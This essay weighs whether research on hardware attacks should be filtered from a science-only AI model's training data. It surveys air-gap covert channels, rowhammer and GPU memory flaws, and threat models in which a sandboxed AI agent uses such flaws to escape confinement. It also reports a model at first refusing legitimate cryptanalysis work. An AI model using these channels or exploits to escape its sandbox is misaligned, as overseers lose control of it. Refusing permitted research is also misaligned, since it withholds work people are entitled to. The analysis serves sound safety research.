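The sender and receiver do not need to share hardware if a signal can leave the machine, and some signal nearly always does. A current in a wire creates a magnetic field, which changes when the current changes. Changing magnetic and electric fields produce each other and travel outwards together as a radio wave. Digital circuits switch currents many millions of times a second, so every working computer emits some radio waves. Engineers routinely limit these emissions so that devices don't interfere with one another.

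How well a wire radiates depends on its length relative to the wavelength, which is the speed of light divided by the frequency. At 100 megahertz, in the FM radio band, the wavelength is three metres. A quarter of that, 75 centimetres, makes a good antenna and is an ordinary length for a cable. Software can shape the signal a cable radiates by choosing what data to send along it and when. Kuhn and Anderson demonstrated this with computer displays in 1998.

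Much of the later research comes from Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. In all of it, the sending machine must already be running the attacker's code, because the channel only carries data out. In *Mind The Gap*, Guri (2024) divides an attack into getting in, collecting data and sending it out, and getting in still takes an infected USB drive, a tampered product or a human accomplice. A receiver, such as a compromised phone, must also be within range. Guri counts more than 17 known malicious programs built to attack air-gapped networks and discusses them under USB drives, which suggests that real attackers have mostly found simpler ways to get data out.

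Guri and colleagues have worked through one physical medium after another:

- **Radio and electricity.** *USBee* (2016) uses emissions from USB connections, and *LANTENNA* (2021) uses network cables. A metal enclosure blocks most radio waves, but the slow magnetic fields in *MAGNETO* (2018) pass through it. *PowerHammer* (2018) varies how much current the computer draws, so that someone can read the signal from the power line.
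- **Sound.** Removing the loudspeakers is not enough. *Fansmitter* (2016) changes the speed of the cooling fans, and *PIXHELL Attack* (2024) makes electronic parts inside a screen vibrate by displaying certain patterns.
- **Light.** *ETHERLED* (2022) blinks the status lights on a network card, and other work uses keyboard lights. A camera or light sensor needs a clear view of them.
- **Heat.** In *BitWhisper* (2015), one computer warms up and its neighbour notices with its built-in temperature sensors. This works in both directions, so it can also carry commands in.

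Their published ranges and speeds vary greatly. The last column below shows how long a 256-bit encryption key would take to leak at the highest reported speed.

| Channel | Reported range | Highest reported speed | Time for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PowerHammer*, at the computer's own power line | Along the cable | 1,000 bits per second | 0.26 seconds |
| *PowerHammer*, at the building's electrical panel | Within the building | 10 bits per second | 26 seconds |
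| *USBee* | A few metres | 640 bits per second | 0.4 seconds |
| Keyboard lights, according to Guri | Line of sight | Hundreds of bits per second | Seconds at most |
| *PIXHELL Attack* | 2 metres | 20 bits per second | 13 seconds |
| *MAGNETO* | 12.5 centimetres | 5 bits per second | 51 seconds |
| *Fansmitter* | 8 metres | 900 bits per hour | 17 minutes |
| *BitWhisper* | 40 centimetres | 8 bits per hour | 32 hours |

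These are the best results from experiments that the researchers set up themselves, and data would probably leak more slowly in a noisy office. Owners of secure computers can shield them, keep phones out of the room and monitor for odd signals. Guri warns, however, that monitoring produces many false alarms because other equipment emits similar signals.

### Which secrets fit through

The harm a slow channel can do depends mostly on the size of the secret. At 1,000 bits per second, which is near the top of the table, a 256-bit key takes about a quarter of a second to leak. One terabyte of model weights, which is 8 trillion bits, takes about 250 years.

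| Secret | Size | Time at 1,000 bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 bits | A quarter of a second |
| Page of plain text | 3,000 bytes | 24 seconds |
| Book of plain text | 500,000 bytes | 67 minutes |
| Weights of Gupta's small science model, at two bytes each | 2.7 gigabytes | About 8 months |
| Weights of a large model | 1 terabyte | About 250 years |

Even at the 8,500 bits per second that Nazaraliyev and colleagues achieved between partitions, moving the terabyte would take about 30 years. A channel would have to run without interruption at roughly 250,000 bits per second to move it in one year.

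Air-gap channels therefore threaten keys, passwords and short documents much more than the weights of a large model. Losing a key is still serious, because a key can be as valuable as the data it protects. If thieves have already copied a model's weights in encrypted form, they need only the key from the isolated machine, and most of the channels above could transmit it in under a minute.

Isolation failures don't have the same speed limit. The 181 megabytes that LeftoverLocals exposed for each question would take almost 17 days to cross an air gap at 1,000 bits per second. For stealing a large model, uncleared memory and rowhammer attacks that give access to a GPU's memory are much more useful than signals sent through blinking lights or fan noise.

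## In what sense this research is hazardous

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". This definition is broad enough to include a family's holiday dates, because a burglar could use them. The paper catalogues the ways knowledge can hurt people, but it doesn't estimate how common these harms are or weigh them against the knowledge's benefits. Published hardware attacks clearly fit the definition, but that alone is no reason to remove them from training data. The kind of hazard they pose matters more, because it determines how much of a paper a filter would have to remove.

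### Data, ideas and attention

A data hazard is a risk from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The nearest equivalent in hardware research is working attack code, which saves even experts work. The GPUThor researchers reused exploit code from GPUBreach for the last stage of their attack, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026).

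An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details, because a capable reader can work them out. LeftoverLocals is close to being one. Bostrom adds that merely showing something is possible can encourage others to try it. Four more attacks on graphics cards had followed GPUHammer by the end of August 2026, but two of them came from the same university as GPUHammer, so imitation by outsiders explains only part of the increase.

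An attention hazard arises when someone points out which of many known possibilities is the most potent. Attackers have many options and limited time, so a good survey helps them even if it contains no new facts. The literature on air-gap channels contains several such surveys, which list the channels' ranges and speeds. A model that could identify, on request, which published attack suits a particular machine would help attackers in the same way.

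A filter could remove attack code without making an engineering model much less useful, since few engineers need it. The ideas behind the attacks are much harder to remove because they are mostly facts about what effects exist, and ordinary teaching about memory chips includes such facts. One example is that activity in one row of memory drains charge from the row next to it.

Bostrom also lists an "artificial intelligence hazard", in which the threat comes from a program's intelligence rather than from any machinery it initially controls. His example is a superintelligence that can only exchange text with human gatekeepers and might "hack or talk its way out of its confinement". Training a model only on science is meant to make it bad at persuading its gatekeepers, but research on hardware attacks could make it better at hacking.

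### The case for filtering in five premises

An argument for removing this research from the corpus of a science-only model needs roughly these premises:

1. The knowledge lets a model do harm, or help a person do harm, that would otherwise be out of reach.
2. The model would get the knowledge mainly from texts that a developer can identify.
3. Removing those texts removes the capability lastingly.
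4. The removal leaves the model's competence in engineering largely intact.
5. No cheaper measure protects as well.

The argument fails if any of these premises is completely false, but most of them can be partly true. For example, a filter that made an attack take a month instead of a day might be worth having, even if a determined attacker would still succeed. The sections from "Whether a model could learn the same things without the texts" to "Other ways to limit the risk" discuss premises 2 to 5.

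Rowhammer can do harm, but Premise 1 is about how much more harm someone could do with the model's knowledge than without it. That depends on who wants to do the harm. In misuse, a person with a harmful aim asks the model for help, but could also read the papers, search the web or ask a different model. In the other case, nobody has asked for anything harmful, but the model pursues aims outside its task, such as getting more computing power or avoiding being switched off. If the developer has cut the model off from the internet, it has only what it learned in training, what its users show it and what it can work out.

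### What access an attack needs

Knowledge of an attack is useless without access to the target. Published attacks differ greatly in the access they require. An AI agent, meaning a model that can run programs and act on the results, would have some kinds of access but not others.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Would an agent that runs code have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rowhammer on a graphics card | Ordinary permission to run programs on a susceptible card | Yes, if its work uses such a card |
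| Reading uncleared GPU memory | A program on the victim's GPU, before the owner installs a fix | Yes, if it shares an unpatched GPU |
| Measuring a device's power supply | Instruments at the device | Usually not |
| Fault injection by light or electromagnetic pulse | Equipment at the device | Usually not |
| Covert channel across an air gap | Code on the isolated computer and a receiver in range | It could send, but would need a receiver |

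A model that only answers questions has none of this access. Its calculations run on a GPU, but the serving software decides how they use the memory, so any attack needs a person to carry it out.

If the attack is that person's idea, the model contributes knowledge and skill. The knowledge adds little, because the GPUBreach paper and its code are public. The skill is scarcer, because Lin and colleagues had to work out undocumented facts about how NVIDIA's driver arranges its records in memory, and few people could repeat that work on a new card without help. A model that explained the paper and adapted the method could help an amateur considerably. But any strong programming model, even one trained without any rowhammer research, might do the same if the user pasted the paper into the conversation. Filtering by one developer would also do little to stop an attacker who could switch to an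 unfiltered general model.

If the model itself wants to carry out an attack, it has to get a user to run its code. This could happen, since scientists often run code from a model without reading every line. But the code would have to escape notice, and a science-only model should be poor at predicting what people overlook. Time is another obstacle. GPUThor needed four days, and most users would wonder why a simulation was still running after that long.

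Premise 1 is much more plausible for an agent. In their work on GPUThor, Lin and colleagues assume that the attacker has no special privileges and can only start programs on the graphics card. An agent that runs simulations on a workstation has this access from the start. The attack leads from an ordinary program to full control of the host computer, even on a machine with no other users, so an agent could use it to escape a sandbox.

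This reasoning applies less to the hardware that large models usually run on, GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, because nobody has yet demonstrated a rowhammer attack on it. But an agent's programs often run on a different machine from the model, and researchers have demonstrated attacks on CPU memory. *Preventing Rowhammer Exploits via Low-Cost Domain-Aware Memory Allocation* (2024) cites a 2022 study in which every recent DDR4 chip tested was vulnerable. It also cites attacks that start from another virtual machine, one of the simulated computers that cloud companies use to keep customers apart.

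Keeping a model ignorant of its own confinement has been proposed before. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* proposes leaving out documents about a model's internal workings and about methods for detecting and stopping misaligned AI. It predicts large gains in safety with almost no loss of general ability. A crude version would drop all machine learning papers on arXiv. That might be tolerable for a model trained on the whole web, but Gupta's small science model, for example, was trained mostly on arXiv.

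### Ben-Moshe's proposal

In a 2023 forum post, *On excluding dangerous information from training*, Ben-Moshe asks developers of the most capable models to leave out security knowledge that helps attackers. Ben-Moshe, whose LessWrong profile mentions a doctorate in mathematics and a background in cybersecurity research, takes all the examples from computer security, mostly from software. They include known vulnerabilities and the code that exploits them, general attack techniques, attackers' tools, and the standard protections in compilers and operating systems, which attackers need to understand to get around them.

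Ben-Moshe thinks filtering would make misuse considerably harder. A malicious person would have to train an advanced model, or obtain the filtered model's weights and fine-tune them, and both take skill, money and time. Professionals with a legitimate need, such as people who test their clients' security by attacking it, could train narrow models for the purpose.

*Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* makes a similar case for the *Deep Ignorance* work on biology. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, which leaves the knowledge in its weights. If they publish the weights, anyone can remove the refusals by fine-tuning. A model that never learned the material is unlikely to be much help even with all its safeguards defeated. This is a good argument for filtering over refusal training when the model would be an important source of help, but it is weaker for hardware attacks,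 because an attacker can also use published code and other models.

Ben-Moshe argues that filtering would give safety researchers more time before a model with its own aims could acquire attack techniques. A filtered model could still look them up if it could act as an agent and learn from what it read while working. A strong enough model could also invent them, even without knowing which defences people had built. Ben-Moshe expected both abilities to arrive later than other sources of danger, but explicitly does not claim that filtering would solve alignment or reduce the risks from superintelligence by much.

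AI agents now commonly have the first ability, searching the web and using what they find, so filtering gives little protection against a model with an internet connection. A science-only model in a closed sandbox can't look anything up, so Ben-Moshe's argument still applies to it until it can invent the techniques itself. One commenter worried that the proposal would distract people from an AI "smart enough to learn how to hack computers from scratch". Ben-Moshe agreed that anyone writing on the subject should stress this limit of the proposal.

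Another commenter objected that a model without security knowledge would write insecure code, which people would put on the internet without a proper review, and criminals would take over the machines that ran it. Ideally the model would warn users about this gap and tell them to get secure code from another tool, but the commenter doubted that users in a hurry would listen. The commenter thought it might be safer not to teach a model programming at all, because then it couldn't produce code that appeared to solve one problem while creating another.

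Ben-Moshe replied that writing safe code and attacking code require different knowledge. Programmers need to recognise common mistakes, many of which are ordinary bugs, and material on these should probably stay in the corpus. They don't need to know about attack techniques, or about the standard protections, which the compiler and the operating system apply automatically. They also don't need a record of the specific flaws found in recent years, which mainly helps people attack systems whose owners haven't installed the fixes. Ben-Moshe also questioned whether examples of unsafe code improve a model's own code, since they might teach it to write more of the same. The exchange contained no measurements, though Ben-Moshe pointed to a benchmark from Meta that tests whether models write safe code. At least one reader found the reply convincing.

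Ben-Moshe's answer is convincing for programmers, and part of it carries over to hardware. Someone who writes software to simulate a bridge doesn't need to know about rowhammer. But the answer assumes that somebody else has already built the protections. In hardware, engineers build them, and a science-only model is supposed to be good at engineering. An engineer designing the next version of target row refresh needs to know how attackers got past the last one.

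### The "I win" button

All of this may take rowhammer too seriously. Eight years after the flaw became public, an engineer who had spent a career on hardware and software systems complained in an online debate about AI risk that people use it as an "I win" button. When someone describes a secure system, they mention rowhammer and act as if that settled the matter.

The engineer argues that a real attack requires many things to go right. An attacker must know the exact hardware and software and find a bit worth flipping. The target must run the attacker's code, possibly for days without interruption, and keep working while its memory changes at random, which makes most software crash. A careful designer can prevent several of these conditions. The designer of a satellite controller, for instance, can restrict it to programs stored in read-only memory and have three separate computers vote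 on every result. An attacker would then have to cause the same error in more than one computer at the same moment.

The record mostly supports the engineer. *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks* reviews 32 papers on rowhammer attacks, covering 48 experiments, and reports no known rowhammer attack outside academia. It concludes that the attention rowhammer receives is far out of proportion to its practical relevance. Most studies also test only a few memory modules, as *FlippyRAM* points out, so it is unclear how well laboratory results apply to ordinary computers. The engineer accepts that an absence of known attacks doesn't prove there have been none, but criminals have easier methods, such as leaving an infected USB drive where somebody will pick it up.

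The GPU results of 2026 weaken parts of this argument. The engineer had noted that attacks on error-correcting memory required even more of the attacker, but GPUThor gained control of a host with error correction turned on. An attacker still needs to know the GPU model, but the same few workstation cards are common in offices and clouds.

The target still has to run the attacker's code, the preparation is long, and an attack on a card with error correction is hard to hide. Each error that the card can detect but not repair stops every program running on it and makes it permanently retire the affected row of memory at the next reset. After nine such errors in one bank, or 512 in the whole memory, the card flags itself as defective. At the rate GPUThor caused these errors, an owner who was monitoring the card would probably notice.

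The engineer is probably still right about human criminals, but the comparison changes for an AI agent. The main protection for ordinary targets is that they don't run strangers' code, whereas an agent's owner gives it a machine so that it can run code. An agent can also repeat a tedious procedure for days. And the easier methods that criminals prefer often depend on predicting people, which a science-only model should do badly. Such a model might therefore have more reason than any other attacker to use hardware exploits and side channels.

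An agent trained without research on hardware attacks could still try to exploit ordinary software flaws. These are usually easier to exploit than a weak memory cell, and a corpus with a computer security section would cover them too. A filter that removed only hardware attacks could therefore leave in information about the agent's most likely means of escape. Ben-Moshe's broader filter makes more sense in this respect, although it would also remove more material.

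### Openness and coordinated disclosure

Security researchers usually publish their attacks, and defenders make heavy use of the results. *HammerSim* (2026) describes two main ways to study rowhammer on real hardware, which are using FPGAs (chips with reconfigurable circuits) and running attack software. An FPGA can't reproduce an operating system or the behaviour of a full server, so realistic tests of defences have depended on exploit code. *HammerSim* offers a simulator as an alternative, but making it accurate required extensive rowhammer experiments on real memory modules.

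NVIDIA also based its advice to customers on published research. Its July 2025 notice cited the GPUHammer paper as evidence that error correction solved the problem. A year later, GPUThor showed that it did not. Without the second paper, owners would have depended on NVIDIA to tell them this.

Under coordinated disclosure, researchers report a flaw privately to the manufacturer and wait until an agreed date to make it public, so that a fix can come first. NVIDIA asked Lin and colleagues to keep GPUThor secret for 118 days, until the date it planned to publish a security notice.

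An embargo works best when a fix is ready by the time it ends, as happened for some of the flaws behind LeftoverLocals. Rowhammer is a weakness in the memory chips themselves, so an update can't remove it. After the GPUThor embargo, owners received advice to avoid sharing cards between customers, monitor the error counts and restrict untrusted programs. The details of the attack could remain useful for as long as the cards stay in service, and any model trained after the embargo can learn them unless its developer removes the paper.

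Supporters of openness are right that secrecy would hurt defenders, but filtering a corpus is a much smaller step. The papers remain published, and researchers can still read them. Defenders lose one model's help with the subject. That loss could become serious if most engineers come to work through such models, and it is a drawback to weigh under premise 4, but it is not a reason to think the knowledge is harmless.

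The fact that this research is already public does not show that it is harmless. Bostrom calls it a mistake to assume that a public idea can do no further harm, since new discussion draws attention to it. Clumsy suppression can also draw attention to an idea by suggesting that it is valuable. A developer who published a list of the hardware papers it had filtered out would give attackers a reading list, although they could probably have compiled it themselves.

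The public availability of this research is still a fairly good answer to the worry about misuse. A person who can read the paper, download the code and consult a general model gains little from a science-only model that has read the same paper. Public availability is a poor answer to the worry about a confined agent, because a model in a closed sandbox can't look the paper up and has read it only if the developer included it in the training data. Premise 1 is therefore weak for a model that only answers questions, but reasonable for an isolated agent that runs its own code on susceptible hardware, provided that the agent couldn't have worked out the attack unaided.

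## Whether a model could learn the same things without the texts

Ben-Moshe conceded that a strong enough model could invent attack techniques without having read about them. Premise 2 depends on how hard that would be, because removing the papers achieves little if the model can get the same knowledge in other ways. The model could observe the hardware it runs on, reason from the physics and engineering that stay in the corpus, or experiment on a real machine until something works.

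### What a program can observe from inside

In 2022 the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, argued that only output side channels are inevitable, although people who work in computer security often say this of side channels in general. Output side channels are the ordinary kind, which reveal information about a computation to someone outside it. An input side channel would carry information about the outside world to a program inside the computer, and Dalrymple thinks a careful developer can close these.

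The argument treats the program as a mathematical function f of an input x, with no clock, no network connection and no source of random numbers. Each step then follows from f and x alone. Any machine that runs the program correctly takes it through the same steps, whether the machine is a warehouse of graphics processors or a room full of clerks with pencils. If S is the full record of the steps and M is the machine, then

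P(S | f, x, M) = P(S | f, x)

The machine doesn't affect what happens inside the program, so the program can't get any information about the machine that isn't already in f and x.

The choice of inputs therefore determines what the program can learn. Davidad's strict standard for safe inputs is that they should be just as likely in a universe with different physics and different inhabitants. Games of Go that a program plays against itself meet this standard. Simulations of randomly shaped solid objects come close and are more useful to engineers. Davidad did not expect AI companies to choose such inputs, or to enforce strict determinism, unless somebody pressed them to.

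A science-only model fails the test on inputs because its corpus describes the physics of this universe and the chips people make. Determinism could still keep the model from learning which chip it is running on or how weak that chip's memory cells are, but not from learning how memory chips work in general.

Some readers objected that even a correct computation contains hints about the machine, because computers round numbers. If a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 1,000, 4 and 4 from left to right, it gets 1,004, rounds that to 1,000, and does the same with the second 4, for a total of 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A machine that splits a long sum among eight processor cores adds the numbers in a different order from a machine with one core, so the last digits of the total are a clue to the number of cores. The format a computer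 uses to store very small numbers or mark invalid results gives further clues.

Davidad replied that binary numbers and the usual ways of storing them are natural choices that many other civilisations would probably make too, and that developers should remove details that vary between vendors. The objector answered that small clues add up, and that nobody knows how many an AI would need. The dispute hardly matters for a science-only model, since textbooks in its corpus already explain these number formats.

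Another objection was that real machines make mistakes. Cosmic rays flip bits, chips overheat and processors have design errors. Davidad answered with figures from a US government study, which found between 0.2 and 20 memory faults per billion device-hours in large computing clusters. Training GPT-3 took roughly 1 to 3 million device-hours. The expected number of faults is the rate multiplied by the time:

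- At the low end, 0.2 ÷ 1,000,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 0.0002 faults.
- At the high end, 20 ÷ 1,000,000,000 × 3,000,000 = 0.06 faults.

Even at the high end, about 94 percent of such training runs would finish without a fault. The estimate is rough. If "device" in the study means one memory chip, a processor with many chips would have proportionally more faults, and a longer training run would also have more. But davidad also argued that, however many faults occur, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray is random and so carries no useful information about the outside world.

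That argument doesn't cover rowhammer, because the program's own activity causes the errors. Which bits flip depends on which cells are weak and which rows are neighbours, so the errors contain information about the chip. One commenter speculated that a program able to cause these errors might use them as a crude clock. Davidad pointed out that blockchain contracts, small programs that many computers must run with identical results, are already fully deterministic, and thought that AI training could be too without becoming noticeably slower. If so, a developer could probably prevent a model that only trains and answers questions from observing its own hardware.

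An agent with tools can read a clock, run programs in parallel and repeat an experiment as often as needed, and each of these abilities violates one of davidad's conditions. In *ProcReverser*, Lyu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents can learn this way. They wrote 26 questions about processor features that matter for Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit the traces a processor leaves when it wrongly guesses which instructions come next. The agents had to design experiments, write the test programs and interpret the timings, without access to the answers.

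| Processor | What the agents could have read about it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| XuanTie C910, a commercial chip | Its design is public | 65 of 80 attempts correct (81.3 percent) |
| A simulated processor | The researchers changed and hid its settings | 83 of 100 attempts correct (83.0 percent) |
| SiFive P550, a commercial chip | Some published attack research | Conclusions on 23 of 26 questions, not scored |

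The simulated processor provides the best evidence, because the model couldn't have memorised settings that nobody had published. The agents correctly estimated that one version of the processor could store 8 return addresses and another could store 16. They were much less reliable without a strict procedure. A single agent with no automatic check on its evidence was right only 18 percent of the time on the same simulated processor. Even a team of five agents without that check concluded that the processor was fetching data in advance, although the researchers had switched this feature off.

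These agents could measure a machine they knew almost nothing about, but they didn't have to decide what to measure. People had written the questions based on published research on Spectre. An agent that had never come across that research would first have to suspect that such features exist and matter.

### What follows from a textbook

A model could reach that suspicion by reasoning. A corpus without any research on rowhammer would still explain how memory cells hold charge and how a chip activates a row. It would also explain that two wires running close together act as a weak capacitor, so a voltage change on one of them moves a little charge on the other. The effect follows from these facts. Suppose each activation removes a fraction d of the charge that a neighbouring cell can afford to lose. If the losses simply add up, then after n activations the cell has lost n × d of its margin,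 and it fails if

n × d > 1

before the next refresh restores the charge. The largest possible n also comes from ordinary specifications. With a refresh every 32 milliseconds and 45 nanoseconds between activations, a chip can fit in about 711,000 activations. So a cell is at risk if one activation removes more than about 1/711,000 of its margin.

The textbook does not give the value of d. The memory is safe if d is one in a million, but the cell fails after 100,000 activations if d is one in 100,000. The same reasoning fits the 139,000 activations that the weakest cells needed in 2014, the median of about 11,000 on most of the graphics cards in *GDDRHammer*, and the eight cards in that study that had no flips. A model can work out that the effect should exist and should get worse as cells shrink, but it needs measurements to know how strong the effect is in a particular card.

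Most of the other attacks divide in the same way:

| Weakness | Textbook fact that implies it | What someone has to measure or look up |
|---|---|---|
| Faults from voltage or clock changes | Logic gates need time to settle | How much margin the chip has, and what the wrong value does |
| Timing and power side channels | Work and current depend on the data | How large the signal is compared with the noise |
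| Radio signals across an air gap | Changing currents radiate | How far the signal carries in a given building |
| Uncleared GPU memory | Memory keeps its contents until something overwrites them | Whether the vendor's product clears it |

Whether memory is cleared depends least on physics and most on a decision by the vendor. A model can't derive that decision, but an agent on the machine can check it with a short test. By contrast, a model that is good at number theory could rediscover the RSA attack without measuring anything.

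These derivations look easier than they are, because the reader already knows where they lead. Engineers had known for decades that memory cells leak and that nearby wires interfere with one another, but rowhammer became public only in 2014. Someone has to think to ask whether a program could cause the interference on purpose. However, users would ask a science-only model many questions that point in this direction. A user who asks how to make memory cells smaller without losing data is partly asking how strongly the cells disturb their neighbours.

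### Facts that a corpus implies but never states

A filter would also miss texts that hint at the attacks. A specification for memory chips might describe target row refresh without mentioning rowhammer, and a reader could work out what the refresh defends against.

Language models can make inferences of this sort during training. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) calls this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning. "Out of context" means that the evidence is scattered through the training data and is not in the prompt. For example, a set of documents might give the distances between an unnamed city and many well-known ones. Together, those distances are enough to identify the city. In five groups of tasks, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned models on data that only implied a fact. The models could then state the fact and use it in new tasks without first writing out any reasoning.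 GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

Both models are now several generations old, and later experiments have extended the finding. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), Betley and colleagues showed that a model can describe a behaviour it was trained to display, even when the training data contained only examples of it. *Out-of-Context Abduction* itself finds that models can use facts from earlier training to make inferences about examples they see later.

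It isn't clear how far this applies to a filtered corpus. Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned their models on data prepared for each task, whereas hints about rowhammer would be a tiny part of a pretraining corpus, mixed in with many other reasons for refreshing memory. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 suggests that stronger models need less help, which is a reason to test filters on large models as well as small ones. A model that can reason at length when it answers doesn't need to have made the inference during training, because it can start from the specification and try to work out what target row refresh is for.

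### Search without understanding

A search can also exploit a physical effect without being given a description of it. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit. A genetic algorithm tests random designs, keeps and recombines the ones that score best, makes small random changes, and tests again. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone using 100 logic cells on a reconfigurable chip. It had no clock, and each cell passed a signal on within a few nanoseconds, while the slower tone took a millisecond to complete one cycle. Many people thought such a circuit was impossible.

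The algorithm tested 50 designs in each of 5,000 generations, at about five seconds per design, or about two weeks in total. The final circuit worked perfectly as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope, and it needed only 32 of the 100 cells. Several of those 32 had no connected path to the output, but the circuit worked less well when Thompson held their values constant. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic fields. Engineers normally design digital chips so that they can ignore such effects, but the algorithm followed no digital design rules and selected circuits only by their score.

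*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes attempts to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal of its own, from ten transistors. Ten of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating, because they had become radio receivers. They used the copper tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The researchers had given the algorithm no information about radio. Other circuits stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench or disconnected the oscilloscope that was measuring them.

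These circuits depended on the exact hardware that produced them. When Bird and Layzell replaced the transistors in one oscillator with nominally identical ones, its frequency changed by as much as 30 percent. When they simulated the oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuits, the simulated versions did not oscillate. Thompson's circuit worked over the ten-degree temperature range it was exposed to during the experiment, but began to make errors outside it. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent, and the algorithm needed 100 more generations to restore perfect performance.

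Both experiments show that a search can exploit physical effects without any built-in knowledge of physics, provided that it can run on real hardware. A language model in pretraining has no such access, because it only predicts text. An agent that developers train by rewarding success on real machines does have access, and could find a hardware weakness by accident in the same way, without any intention to attack.

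The search also needs a score that rewards small improvements. Thompson's earlier attempts failed because the scoring only checked whether the output counted as a 0 or a 1. Layzell had to reward strong signals even when they were pure noise, because otherwise evolution had no partial successes to build on. Hardware attacks tend to give poor feedback on partial progress. A memory cell that has lost half its margin still returns the correct bit, so a program that is halfway to causing an error gets the same result as one that does nothing. A blind search would probably fail for this reason. A model that had worked out the physics could use it to direct the search and continue without intermediate feedback.

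### What AI systems had found by late 2026

The clearest examples of AI systems discovering new attacks come from cryptography. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two results by Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic introduced in April 2026. One is an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method meant to resist quantum computers, which had survived two years of expert review in a US government competition. The model found a hidden symmetry in the mathematics that reduced the work needed to break the smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The discovery took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The person supervising the model was not an expert in that branch of cryptography and mostly managed the project.

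The other result is a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. Full AES with a 128-bit key scrambles its input in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to measure the full cipher's safety margin. The model made the best attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still impractical because it assumes the attacker can obtain 2^105 encrypted messages. Neither result affects any system in use, although AI companies have since begun to restrict access to some of their cryptographic findings.

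In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), an outside cryptographer considered the two results very different in quality. *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) reports further results from models tested on a new benchmark: a way to recover the key of another cipher, SpoC, and an error in the published security proof of a scheme called KINDI.

Cryptanalysis suits language models because it is mathematics. A computer can check many of the results, and no one has to build or measure anything. The models' success at it is therefore better evidence about discoveries like the RSA attack than about rowhammer. The models also relied heavily on earlier papers. Cryptographers had already proved that a symmetry of the right kind would lead to an attack on HAWK, but didn't know whether anyone could find one. Mythos Preview found it after reviewing the literature extensively.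 The AES attack extends a long series of published attacks. Without that literature, a model would have had to work out much more itself.

Training texts can also make a model less likely to look for new attacks. Mythos Preview at first refused to look for a better attack on AES, on the grounds that so many experts had studied the cipher that nothing was left to find. The researcher had to tell it several times to aim for something new. A model that had never read that a chip was secure might be more likely to test the chip.

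The results on hardware are more modest, and most of them concern code. MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026), in *Mjolnir*, used agents to examine the security chips that check a computer's software when it starts up. The engineers who maintain these projects confirmed 64 of the agents' findings as previously unknown security bugs, though the total may count some bugs more than once. Five were in the hardware design of OpenTitan, an open-source chip, and the scan that found them cost about $146. Errors in a hardware design are serious because nobody can correct them once the chip is made. But the agents found these by reading the design, which is written in a kind of programming language, and didn't carry out any physical attacks. When they suspected that a chip lacked a defence against fault injection, they couldn't confirm it without the chip.

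Other discoveries have less to do with the physics of hardware. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) reports a flaw that an internal research model helped to find in EDK II, the project on which most server firmware is based. This too is a flaw in code, since firmware is the software built into a device. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes agents that correctly identified vulnerabilities in the firmware of small devices only after people specified how to validate each finding. When the researchers just asked for vulnerabilities, the agents mostly guessed.

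Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, come closest to discovering new side channels. Their system, which runs on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, read documentation for the iPhone's operating system and proposed ways an ordinary app might infer what the user was doing. A second stage rejected proposals that contradicted the documentation, needed special permissions or didn't work in a quick test. The system found 39 measurements that no earlier study had reported. Using only channels missing from the earlier studies, it was right 95.0 percent of the time about which of 100 apps the user had opened.

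This result suggests that removing papers about side channels may not stop a model from learning to find them. The system worked from ordinary documentation for programmers, which a computer engineering corpus would certainly contain. But the researchers also gave it examples of channels from earlier studies and told it what kind of leak to look for. The channels it found are also all in software. Xu and colleagues explicitly exclude power use, radio emission and direct measurement of the processor's internal state, which would need different equipment and checks.

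There seems to be no published case of an AI system independently discovering a new physical weakness like rowhammer. Specialist research groups, which may use AI tools, continue to find flaws in processors. In September 2026, for example, the VUSec group disclosed a new form of Spectre that affects Intel, AMD and Arm chips (Kovacs, 2026, *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*).

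Some people in the industry expect specialists to remain necessary. In TechRadar's *AI is changing security testing, but not all vulnerabilities are created equal*, Axel York Poschmann, a vice president at the cryptography company PQShield, argues that language models are good at connecting information across large amounts of code, whereas side-channel analysis means extracting a faint signal from careful measurements. The field already relied on statistics and structured data before language models arrived, so he expects AI to improve it gradually rather than transform it. PQShield works in hardware security and has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound within its limits, because someone still has to connect the instruments.

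The academic survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) is less reassuring. It argues that agents reduce the expertise and cost that side-channel attacks require. Its main example is a 2023 system in which a language model read a description of a device, wrote scripts to probe it, and improved them using statistics from each test. The two views are compatible, since an agent could make an expert only slightly faster and still make a beginner much more capable. *ProcReverser* also suggests that the need for specialists is shrinking where software alone can take the measurements, as with rowhammer and timing.

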